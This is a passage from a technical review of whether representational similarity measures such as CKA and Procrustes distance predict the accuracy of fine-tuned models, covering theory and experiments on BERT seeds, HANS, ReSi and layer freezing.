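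The proof for this version uses model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Let ψ be the map from Z₁ to Z₂, and h₂ the second model's head. Then h₂(ψ(z₁)) = h₂(z₂) for every input, so the first model's layer, followed by ψ and h₂, reproduces the second model's answers without using the first model's own head. This requires that chaining two maps in the family gives another map in the family.

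A CKA value below 1 doesn't show whether two layers meet this definition. If the family is all linear maps, tables A and C from the four-input example meet it exactly, because multiplying a coordinate by ten can be undone, yet their CKA is only 0.71. Tables A and B have a CKA of almost 1 but don't meet it, because no map can recover the lost label from B. So no CKA threshold below 1, such as 0.95 or 0.99, guarantees that the theorem applies. Almudévar and Ortega also use a graded score, the share of one layer's variance that the best map from the other layer explains, calculated in both directions and reported as the lower value. With linear maps, this score is 0.99 for A and B, so like CKA it can be high when the definition isn't met.

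Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, the chance that stitching preserved more than 95% of accuracy approached 1 as the graded score approached 1, though many pairs with low scores also preserved that much. CKA tracked one version of the graded score closely (R² = 0.94) in a subset of simple, fully connected networks. Almudévar and Ortega, who tested no Transformers, describe CKA as an "empirical proxy" for usable information.

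*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves a bound on how much extra error stitching causes when representations are imperfectly similar. The bound uses kernel alignment, which becomes CKA once the tables are centred. When the later part of the network is nonlinear, the bound requires it to be Lipschitz, meaning that it can enlarge any difference between two inputs by at most some fixed factor. These factors multiply from layer to layer. If each of the five layers after layer 7 can double a difference, together they can enlarge it 32 times. So the bound can be valid but too loose to be very informative about a deep network.

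### Same function, different representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study a type of network simple enough to describe all its solutions exactly. A two-layer linear network computes

output = W₂W₁x

and its hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. The hidden representation changes, and unless Q is a rotation or reflection (perhaps with a uniform rescaling), its CKA with the original generally falls below 1.

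In a small example, each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to output x₁.

| Network | Hidden representation | Output | CKA with network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x₁, 3x₂) | x₁ | 1 |
| 2 | (x₁, 0) | x₁ | 0.11 |
| 3 | (x₁, 3x₂) | x₂ | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 3x₂) | Cannot recover x₁ | 0.99 |

CKA ranks these networks in almost exactly the reverse order of their performance on this task. Networks 1 and 2 compute the same function, but their CKA is only 0.11 because network 1 also has a large feature that its output ignores. Network 3 has the same hidden layer as network 1, but its output weights use the large feature instead, so it computes an unrelated function. Network 4 has lost the only feature the task needs, yet its CKA with network 1 is 0.99.

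Braun and colleagues sort all the weights that fit the training data as well as possible into four overlapping sets:

- General solutions are all such weights.
- Least-squares solutions also make the overall map W₂W₁ as small as possible.
- Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the combined squared size of the hidden activations and the output weights.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions minimise the combined squared size of W₁ and W₂.

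General and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden representation. For example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the network's task while making the hidden vectors of the training items trace the outline of an elephant. But the training data determine the hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection in each of the two minimum-norm sets. Any two networks from the same set therefore have a CKA of 1 if they solve the same task. Representations can still differ between the two sets.

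A network might end up with a minimum-norm solution because it needs to be robust to noise in its weights. Robustness to input noise doesn't have this effect. It selects the least-squares solutions, which still allow almost any representation, because the error from input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁. For example, adding noise ε to x₁ makes networks 1 and 2 both output x₁ + ε, whatever else is in the hidden layer.

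Suppose every weight in W₁ and W₂ gets independent noise with a small variance v. Noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations, so large activations cause large errors even if they don't normally affect the output. Noise in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, so large output weights increase the error too. Ignoring terms in v², the expected squared error is 12v for network 1 and 3v for network 2. The difference comes entirely from network 1's unused activation 3x₂, whose variance is 9. The networks most robust to weight noise therefore have small activations and small output weights. With suitably scaled noise, they are exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions.

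Braun and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, the hidden representation of the training inputs gives no information about the error on a second dataset. For example, suppose the inputs have a third feature, x₃, which is always 0 in training. The weights on x₃ then have no effect on any training input, so two networks can have identical hidden representations of the training data and still respond differently when x₃ is not 0. Likewise, if accuracy on HANS depends on something that hardly varies in MNLI, even a perfect similarity score on MNLI sentences would not reveal a difference in HANS accuracy between two models. BERT is not linear, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but it seems likely to have the same problem.

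Nonlinear networks have some of this freedom to change hidden activations without changing predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. However, they used an optimiser built for the purpose, and their theory covers which solutions exist but not which ones training tends to reach.

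*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a related theorem about softmax classifiers, which turn label scores into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same output probabilities, their last layers must differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires more labels than the last layer has dimensions. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can meet this condition, but an MNLI classifier with 768 dimensions and three labels can't. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between three scores, and so on at most two directions of the layer. Two models could therefore differ in the other 766 directions and still give the same probabilities.

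Even with enough labels, the theorem applies only when the two models' output probabilities are exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output probabilities become arbitrarily close while their last layers stay far from any linear match. They rearrange clusters of inputs, together with the head weights for the corresponding labels, and then make the head weights larger. As the weights grow, both models become nearly certain of the same answers, so their probabilities converge. They also found dissimilar representations in ordinary image classifiers with similarly good performance.

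### What a score implies for linear readouts

Some similarity measures have an exact meaning in terms of linear readouts, which are linear functions that predict one number per input from a layer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures how closely the predictions of two layers' best readouts agree when both are fitted to the same random targets, with a penalty on large weights. Each input's target is drawn independently. Agreement is the dot product of the two lists of predictions, averaged over many random sets of targets and normalised so that a layer compared with itself scores 1. If the penalty falls on large predictions instead, the result is a CCA measure, the average squared canonical correlation.

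CKA measures functional agreement averaged over all possible tasks, of which MNLI is only one. The average gives more weight to tasks that depend on large directions. With the penalty that corresponds to CKA, the readout for the target x₂ is 9x₂ on both network 1 and network 4. For the target x₁, it is x₁ on network 1 and 0 on network 4. The agreement on x₂ adds 81 to the total, while the failure on x₁ removes only 1, so CKA is 0.99 even though only one of the two layers can support the task.

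Harvey and colleagues also show that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised layers guarantees a small average gap between readout predictions. The reverse holds only if the layers differ in few dimensions, because when the difference is spread over many dimensions, the average gap can be small even though the Procrustes distance is large.

An auditor would prefer a guarantee for every task to an average, and *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance designed to provide one. The method rescales both layers to the same total variance and fits a ridge regression to each, a linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. The distance is meant to be the largest root-mean-square gap between the two sets of predictions over all tasks whose targets have a mean square of at most 1. For any λ above 0, the distance is zero only if the rescaled layers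 differ by a rotation or reflection.

The derivation of the GULP formula swaps the order of a maximum over tasks and an average over inputs. That swap can raise the result but never lower it, so the computed GULP distance is best treated as an upper bound on the largest gap between the two models' predictions on any task. If two sets of predictions differ by at most d in root-mean-square terms, their root-mean-square errors on the same task also differ by at most d. A small GULP distance therefore guarantees similar performance on every task.

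The theorem has three limits. It applies to refitted regressions, not the models' own heads. It holds in one direction only, because two layers can lead to quite different predictions with equally large errors. The result also depends heavily on λ. By the GULP formula, with λ = 0.001, network 1 is about equally far from network 2 (1.00) and network 4 (0.99), since each has lost one feature. With λ = 1, the distances are 0.63 and 0.09, the same ranking as CKA gives. The task requires network 2 to be closer, but neither setting gives that result, because a measure that covers all tasks does not depend on which feature this task needs.

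Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 pretrained image models. They assigned random target numbers to 5,000 images, fitted a ridge regression to each model's representation, and compared the predictions of every pair of models on other images. For each ridge penalty λ they tried, the GULP distance with the same λ had the highest rank correlation with the gaps in predictions, ahead of CKA and the CCA measures. When they replaced ridge regression with logistic regression, a standard classifier, GULP did no better than the older measures. Regression error changes smoothly with the prediction, but a classifier's answer can flip after a tiny change near the boundary between two labels and stay the same after a large change elsewhere. Harvey and colleagues also leave classifiers to future work. The heads of fine-tuned models are usually classifiers, for which the link between similar representations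 and similar predictions is still unproved.

### What theory predicts for models with one backbone

None of these theorems assumes that the two models started from the same weights. A few predictions follow if we add that assumption.

Similarity should be high whenever fine-tuning changes the backbone's representations only a little. Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if two models are each within 0.1 of the backbone, they are within 0.2 of each other, regardless of which tasks they learned or how well.

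Features that the new task doesn't need may also keep the scores high. Suppose the backbone's hidden layer is that of network 1, (x₁, 3x₂), and the new task needs only x₁. If the new head puts little weight on the second unit, that unit gets only a weak training signal, and 3x₂ changes little. All the fine-tuned models then share a large feature that doesn't affect their performance. Even a model that lost x₁ would have a CKA of 0.99 with the others. Differences that affect performance could therefore change CKA only in the second or third decimal place.

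For claim A, about the accuracy gap between two fine-tuned models, theory suggests that models with very similar representations should have a small gap, at least with refitted readouts, while models with dissimilar representations may have any gap at all. On a plot of performance gap against representational distance, the points would fill a wedge. This could produce a positive correlation, but it might vanish if all the pairs lie within a narrow range of distances. Claim B has the same form, since a model close enough to the best one must be nearly as good, but a model far from it may also be good.

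Claim C covers both gaining a new ability and keeping an old one. If a fine-tuned last layer is very close to the backbone's, a readout fitted to it can't do much better than one fitted to the backbone. A large gain over probing the frozen backbone therefore requires the layer to change, though a change doesn't ensure a gain. Keeping an old ability requires more than a high CKA with the backbone if the model must still use its old head. Fine-tuning could rotate the whole layer, which would leave CKA at 1 while the old head gave wrong answers. A measure that compares the units directly may therefore be more informative about retention than one that ignores rotations.

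Theory doesn't settle how close real fine-tuned models are, whether their heads rely on large directions or small ones, or how similar those heads become when trained from different random weights. It gives the least reason to expect a correlation when similarity is measured on familiar inputs and accuracy on unfamiliar ones, as with MNLI and HANS. Any correlation found there must come from regularities in how these models train.

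## Experiments with many fine-tuning runs of one backbone

Using 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned from one backbone, Ding and colleagues found a clear correlation between representational similarity on MNLI sentences and accuracy on HANS. There is little theoretical reason to expect this correlation. Experiments on test data similar to the training data, where a correlation might seem more likely, have given weaker and less consistent results. This is partly because runs that differ only in seed often have almost the same true accuracy, which leaves little variation to predict.

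### How the 100 BERT models differ

The 100 models are nearly tied on MNLI but differ widely on parts of HANS. HANS has 30 kinds of sentence pair in six categories, and the models performed fairly consistently in five of these. The subject-object swaps belong to the sixth, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The category has five kinds of pair (the examples here are made up):

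| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The nurse thanked the guard / The guard thanked the nurse | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse near the guard saw the clerk / The clerk saw the guard | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The nurse saw the clerk who the guard thanked / The clerk saw the guard | 9% | 67% | 33% |
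| Conjunction | The nurse saw the clerk and the guard / The clerk saw the guard | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the guard / The nurse thanked the guard | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy over the whole category ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Random guessing would give 50% because HANS merges "contradiction" and "neither" into one label. Most models did worse than chance because they usually answered "entailment".

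The models that score higher on this category seem to make more use of word order. Answering "not entailed" more often could also raise a model's score, but that doesn't seem to be the main difference between these models. Every model got between 93% and 98% right on pairs that also share all their words but where the second sentence follows from the first.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many points that are equally good on MNLI, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. If so, it would be useful to know whether we can tell from a model's internal activations which kind of end point it has reached, even on sentences where all the models do equally well.

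### Distance from the best model

Ding and colleagues applied their test of claim B to these models, with the model most accurate on this HANS category as the reference. They measured distance using only MNLI sentences and computed a separate rank correlation at each of BERT's 12 layers. A positive correlation means models closer to the reference tended to do better.

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Mean CCA |
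|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
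| Average | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. Including a fifth measure (a variant of mean CCA), there are 60 correlations, all positive. All but one have a p-value below 0.0002, which is well below the significance threshold after correcting for 60 tests. CKA at layer 12 is the exception, with a p-value of 0.028.

Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For CKA at layer 7, τ is 0.49, which means that the model closer to the reference is also the more accurate one in about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That share is 56% for CKA at layer 12 and 70% for Procrustes distance averaged over all layers.

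Closeness to the reference model does predict performance, even when measured on sentences that don't contain the problem. But it would be hard to use for choosing a model from scratch, because Ding and colleagues needed the HANS labels to find the reference. The method would better suit someone who has already tested one model thoroughly and wants to rank new runs without testing them all. Even the best of these 100 models was only slightly better than chance on the HANS category, so the method was ranking models that all did poorly. It is unknown whether closeness to a model that had mastered these sentences would work as well.

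The result also depends on a single reference model. Ding and colleagues partly addressed this when they tested whether the differences between measures were reliable. They drew 2,000 random samples of 100 models, with repeats allowed, and used the most accurate model in each sample as its reference. The most accurate model overall would be missing from about 37% of such samples, so another model often served as the reference. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA did reliably better than Procrustes distance, which did reliably better than CKA. In earlier layers, the differences were not always significant.

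### What the layers suggest

The correlations are highest in the middle layers, where the choice of measure hardly matters. At layer 7, the correlations for the four measures in the table are between 0.64 and 0.66. By layer 12 they range from 0.19 to 0.61, and the order of the measures matches how much weight they give to small directions, with mean CCA first and CKA last.

Ding and colleagues offer this as a likely reason for CKA's weaker results. It also fits the last layer's role. The head computes its prediction from that layer, so the largest directions there probably separate the three MNLI labels. All 100 models separate those labels about equally well, so their differences on HANS may lie in smaller directions. This explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested by removing the directions that the head uses most and checking whether CKA's correlation with HANS accuracy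 rises.

The correlations at layer 1 are harder to explain. One layer of BERT probably can't do much to work out who did what to whom, yet distance from the reference at that layer already correlates with HANS accuracy at about 0.4. Perhaps some property of the whole training run, such as how far it moved the weights, affects both the representations at every layer and HANS accuracy. If so, it might also account for some of the correlation at layer 7, and similarity there would reflect how training went more than what layer 7 does. Checking whether the correlation remains among models equally far from the backbone would help separate these explanations.

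PWCCA did better than CKA in the HANS test, so some of the differences between seeds that a measure like CKA gives little weight to matter for behaviour. This changes how to interpret PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed, which looked like a flaw when Ding and colleagues compared BERT models with different pretraining seeds and found that PWCCA put matching layers far apart.

A researcher who used only CKA and only the last layer, both common choices, would have concluded that similarity is almost useless for predicting HANS accuracy. But layer 7 was found to be the best layer for CKA only after the test, so this result doesn't establish that it is the right layer in general.

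### When the backbone changes too

A second experiment gave much weaker results. Ding and colleagues took ten versions of BERT medium, each pretrained with a different seed. BERT medium is a smaller model, with eight layers of 512 units. They fine-tuned each version on MNLI with ten seeds, producing 100 models from ten backbones. They measured accuracy on two stress tests, one built around antonyms and one around numbers, and repeated the analysis.

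| Test | Models | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS word overlap | 100 from one backbone | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms | 100 from ten backbones | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numbers | 100 from ten backbones | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The correlations for numbers are even weaker than they look. As Ding and colleagues describe their procedure, the reference is itself one of the 100 models, so its distance and shortfall are both zero. Including it raises the expected rank correlation to about 0.03 even if distance and accuracy are otherwise unrelated, and PWCCA's average is no higher.

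The correlations again varied between layers in ways the averages don't show. On the antonym test, correlations at layer 6 were between 0.28 and 0.35 for the three measures, but at the final layer they were 0.08 for Procrustes distance, 0.12 for PWCCA and 0.00 for CKA. On the number test, CKA's correlation was 0.26 at layer 6 and 0.25 at layer 7, while most other results were indistinguishable from zero. CKA did poorly at the last layer on both HANS and the antonym test, so the HANS pattern looks less like an accident of one set of models.

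Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker results. Accuracy varied less on these tests than on HANS, which by itself tends to lower a correlation, and two sources of variation may be harder for a measure to account for than one.

Only nine of the other 99 models share the reference's backbone. If pretraining seeds change representations more than fine-tuning seeds do, those nine will be the closest to the reference regardless of their accuracy, and the distances of the other 90 may mostly reflect which backbone they came from. Computing the correlation separately among the ten models from each backbone would avoid this problem, but so few models give a very imprecise estimate.

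This experiment used different backbones, a different model size and a different test from the HANS experiment, so the drop from about 0.5 to about 0.2 or less can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The drop does show that the HANS result may not hold for other kinds of unfamiliar data.

Ding and colleagues' overall averages for language, between 0.54 and 0.58, can give a misleading impression of these results because they include two tests that don't show whether similarity can pick out the better of two fine-tuned models at the same layer. One test pools all 12 layers of ten pretrained BERT models and correlates distance with a probe's accuracy. Its correlations were between 0.76 and 0.91, largely because depth strongly affects both the representation and the probe's accuracy. In the other test, Ding and colleagues deleted parts of the representations.

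### Why accuracy gaps on familiar data are mostly noise

If two runs score 84.2% and 84.6% on the same test set, the second may have scored higher only because it happened to do better on those particular examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation between runs comes from this kind of chance.

Jordan trained small image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, running the same 64-epoch recipe 60,000 times with different seeds. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that a run's accuracy on one half barely predicted its accuracy on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half averaged only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half, and the best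 run on the first half was not above average on the second.

A simple model explains most of this variation. Suppose a fraction εᵢ of all runs get test item i wrong, and that a run's errors on different items are independent. Each item is then like a biased coin flip, and over n items the variance of a run's accuracy is

Var = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch recipe, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, was about one-twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy. After only four epochs of training, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while the formula predicted 0.22, so some of those runs probably had higher true accuracy than others.

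The same formula applies to the 100 BERT models. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets item i right is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). On average, two models gave different labels on 6.9% of the 9,815 MNLI examples. Some of those disagreements were between two wrong answers, so the average of 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is at most 0.069, and the standard deviation of accuracy is at most 0.19 points. A hundred draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would typically span a little over 0.9 points, and the 100 models spanned 1.2. Luck could therefore account for most of the spread in MNLI accuracy, though probably not all.

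This limits how strongly any similarity measure can correlate with measured accuracy. If true accuracy accounts for a twentieth of the variance in measured accuracy, even a perfect measure of true accuracy would correlate with the measured scores at only about √(1/20), or 0.22.

A similarity score's correlation with accuracy could exceed this limit if a researcher computes the score on the same items used to measure accuracy, because the score might then also reflect which items each model happened to get right. Such a correlation would be of little use for predicting performance on new data.

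Jordan found two exceptions to the general pattern. The first is unstable training. Fine-tuning runs of BERT-large differed significantly in true accuracy, while runs of the smaller BERT-base, which McCoy and colleagues used, differed little. Rerunning the fine-tuning and keeping the best result is worthwhile for BERT-large, but for BERT-base the best result mostly reflects luck. The second exception is a test set that differs systematically from the training data, such as HANS, where runs can differ a great deal in true accuracy. This helps to explain how similarity could predict accuracy on HANS even if runs barely differ in true accuracy on MNLI.

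### Ten runs at a time

Klabunde and colleagues tested claim A in their ReSi benchmark. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained ten models with different seeds, compared the last hidden layers of all 45 pairs, and correlated similarity with three functional differences:

- the gap in accuracy
- the disagreement rate
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both models assign the same probabilities to every label and grows as the probabilities differ

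Klabunde and colleagues used BERT models that don't share a backbone. They expected fine-tuning seeds alone to change BERT too little for a challenging test, so they started from models with different pretraining seeds. For these models on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with the accuracy gap and 0.48 with divergence.

Four other models in the benchmark were each fine-tuned from a single set of pretrained weights. ALBERT is a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer, so Klabunde and colleagues expected fine-tuning to change it more. SmolLM2 is a text-generating model with 1.7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for 500 steps of 16 examples each. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 are a smaller and a larger image model. The table gives the correlations for CKA, with the sign set so that a positive number means pairs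 with more similar representations behaved more alike.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy gap | Disagreement | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | MNLI | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| ALBERT | SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2 | MNLI | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| SmolLM2 | SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-100 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | −0.17 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| ViT-L/32 | ImageNet-100 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
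| ViT-L/32 | CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The median correlation is about 0.2 for the accuracy gap and 0.5 for disagreement, so CKA seems to track whether two models give the same answers better than whether they are equally accurate. This is clearest for the smaller image model on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Pairs with more similar representations had much more similar output probabilities (correlation 0.81), but their accuracies were no closer (−0.17). Procrustes distance gave almost the same correlations, 0.86 and −0.12.

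On MNLI, none of the benchmark's 24 similarity measures correlated significantly with the accuracy gap for either ALBERT or SmolLM2 (correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.25). This would be expected if most of the accuracy gaps between runs were due to chance. For ALBERT, however, several of the same measures correlated clearly with disagreement, so its runs did differ internally.

The correlations with the accuracy gap on SST-2, 0.66 and 0.48, don't necessarily make it a counterexample, because such correlations can arise even if no model is really better than another. On a task with two labels, whenever two models disagree, exactly one of them is right. If two equally good models disagree on 25 of 1,000 sentences, one will typically get about five more right than the other by chance. If they disagree on 100, the typical difference is about ten. Pairs that disagree more therefore tend to have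 larger accuracy gaps, so a measure that tracks disagreement will also track the gap to some extent.

This can't be the full explanation for ALBERT, where the correlation is higher for the accuracy gap than for disagreement. Another possibility is that one or two runs went badly. A bad run appears in nine of the 45 pairs, and each of those pairs is likely to have both low similarity and a large accuracy gap. Even if the other 36 pairs showed no relationship, this one run would produce a rank correlation of about 0.48. Two runs that failed in the same way would produce about 0.69. On SST-2, similarity may therefore identify only failed runs, which is useful but much less so than ranking good models. The significance levels in the benchmark don't rule this out, because they treat the 45 pairs as independent.

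The larger image model's correlation of 0.90 is too high to come only from a split between good and bad runs, which can't produce a rank correlation above about 0.75 unless similarity also tracks accuracy within the groups. The ten runs probably ended at a range of accuracies, with similarity tracking the differences. Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap both reached 0.88, so the result doesn't depend on CKA. This result is the strongest evidence for claim A in the benchmark, but the same model gave a correlation of only 0.05 on ImageNet-100, a set of larger images in 100 classes.

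The image models are also an unusual case of fine-tuning. Klabunde and colleagues trained them on ImageNet-100 for 300 epochs from their pretrained weights, and the models still did worse than older architectures trained from scratch. After that much training, the shared starting point may have had little influence left.

### How much depends on the measure

CKA is not always the best guide to whether two models agree. For SmolLM2 on MNLI, its correlation with divergence was only 0.08, compared with 0.39 for Procrustes distance, 0.53 for PWCCA, and 0.66 for a measure that rotates one representation onto the other and then averages the cosine similarity of matching rows. Using CKA alone would have missed a fairly strong relationship. For ALBERT on the same dataset, however, CKA had a correlation of 0.57 with disagreement, while Procrustes distance had −0.01.

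Klabunde and colleagues also found that rescaling weakened the correlation between Procrustes distance and divergence, from 0.60 to 0.39 for SmolLM2 on MNLI. The overall size of the activations apparently carried information about the model's output probabilities, possibly because larger activations can make the head's answers more confident without changing which label it picks.

The choice of token vectors had a similar effect. When Klabunde and colleagues used mean pooling for ALBERT instead of the start marker's vector, CKA's correlation with disagreement fell from 0.57 to 0.16 on MNLI and from 0.58 to 0.38 on SST-2. This drop is not surprising, because the average includes information about the other tokens that the head never uses directly.

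CKA ranked first for language models across all six of ReSi's tests, but it had the lowest average of the measures in Ding and colleagues' HANS experiment. These findings are easier to reconcile if the largest directions of the last layer mostly encode the answer to the training task. CKA would then be good at detecting whether two models agree on familiar inputs but poor at detecting differences that appear only on unfamiliar ones. ReSi's accuracy and output tests also use only the last layer, where CKA did worst on HANS. Neither benchmark tests both kinds of prediction on the same models, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

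### Newer measures

Researchers are still designing measures to do well on these benchmarks. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) introduces new versions of CKA and of distance correlation, a related measure based on the distances between inputs. It reports that the new versions get the best results so far on several of ReSi's accuracy and output tests for language and image models, and on Ding and colleagues' test of out-of-distribution accuracy.

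The new versions treat the inputs as places that a random walker can visit. Let K be the centred grid of similarities between N inputs in one layer. The method turns it into a table of probabilities for moving from one input to another:

P = (1/N)**11**ᵀ + αK

Here **1** is a column of ones, and α is small enough that no probability is negative. The first term gives every move the same chance, and the second makes moves between similar inputs more likely. Raising P to the power t gives the probabilities of ending at each input after t steps. The multi-scale version of CKA compares these t-step tables instead of the original grids.

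For CKA, the effect of the extra steps can be worked out directly. The rows and columns of K sum to zero, so all the mixed terms vanish and

Pᵗ = (1/N)**11**ᵀ + αᵗKᵗ

Centring removes the first term, and the constant αᵗ doesn't affect CKA, so the multi-scale score is ordinary CKA computed on Kᵗ. If a layer has two principal directions of sizes 100 and 1, they count as 10,000 and 1 when t is 2. More steps make CKA depend even more on the largest directions.

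Ding and colleagues' explanation for CKA's weakness on HANS implies the opposite choice. If a larger t improved results on familiar data, that would fit the idea that the largest directions encode the answer to the training task, but an improvement on HANS would be harder to explain.

The second family combines several layers by multiplying their tables, so the walker takes one step using the similarities in one layer and the next using those in another. Two inputs are strongly connected only if some third input is close to the first in one layer and close to the second in the other. This strengthens patterns that the layers share and weakens those found in only one. If the seed affects the representations at every depth, as the HANS correlations at layer 1 suggest, a combined score could detect a weak signal that recurs in many layers.

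The number of steps and the set of layers are extra choices, and with only ten models per setting, a combination can easily work well by chance. A stricter test would fix both choices on one set of fine-tuned models and then apply them to models from another backbone. It should also include larger language models, since SmolLM2, the largest in either benchmark, is small by current standards.

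## Studies of how far fine-tuned models move from their backbone

Claim C, which concerns similarity to the backbone, is the easiest of the three to use, because anyone who fine-tunes a model already has the backbone and can compare the two without labels or further training. Many studies have mapped which layers move away from the backbone. Far fewer have tested whether that distance predicts performance, and their results conflict.

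### Early layers stay close and later layers move

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, fine-tuned BERT and XLNet, two language models with different pretraining tasks, on MNLI and three other tasks. They ran the backbones and the fine-tuned models on the same general text and computed linear CKA between their layers. The lower layers stayed close to the backbone's, and the top layers moved furthest. In BERT, fine-tuning on a film-review task (SST-2) changed the top layers more than fine-tuning on the other three tasks, which all involve pairs of sentences.

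*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) extended this to 12 tasks and three backbones (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA), using only the start marker's vector. When the layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa or ALBERT model were compared with one another, the similarity heatmap usually split into two blocks. In ALBERT fine-tuned on RTE, a small entailment task, roughly the first 10 layers resembled one another and so did the last 14, but the two groups differed sharply. The early block resembled the backbone's early layers, while the late block didn't resemble any layer of the backbone.

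Two ALBERT models fine-tuned with different seeds had similar representations in their late blocks, so both had moved far from the backbone and changed in similar ways, as the two runs in *RelateAnything* had.

ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning can't change its later weights more than its earlier ones, yet its later representations still changed most. Each layer's input already carries the changes fine-tuning made in the layers below, and small changes can add up with depth. This accumulation probably explains some of the depth pattern in other models too.

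The similarity within the late block suggests that the late layers do little. To check, Phang and colleagues removed the top layers and fed an earlier representation straight into the existing head. Without retraining, RoBERTa scored 95.5 on a set of Yelp reviews with its top four layers removed, compared with 96.1 for the full model. ELECTRA mostly lacked the blocks, and its performance collapsed when almost any number of layers was removed. In this case, CKA between the layers of one model did predict something about how removing layers would affect performance.

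But the representations in the late layers still had to change during fine-tuning. When Phang and colleagues trained a new head on the backbone's own representations, it did much worse at every depth than a head trained on the fine-tuned ones. Most of the change was already present a few layers before the end.

The lower layers often don't need to change at all. Wu and colleagues froze six layers of BERT throughout fine-tuning and measured accuracy:

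| Layers frozen | MNLI | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.05 | 92.43 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| Bottom six | 84.00 | 93.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| Top six | 82.53 | 91.97 | 90.13 | 90.61 |

When BERT's bottom six layers were frozen, their CKA with the backbone was exactly 1, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. Similarity at the lower layers was therefore almost no use for predicting BERT's score. XLNet lost more on one task, QQP, where freezing the bottom six layers lowered its score by 1.5 points. Freezing the top six layers lowered BERT's score by at most 1.5 points, so the lower layers can do much of the adapting when the upper ones can't.

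### The same pattern in newer models, with exceptions

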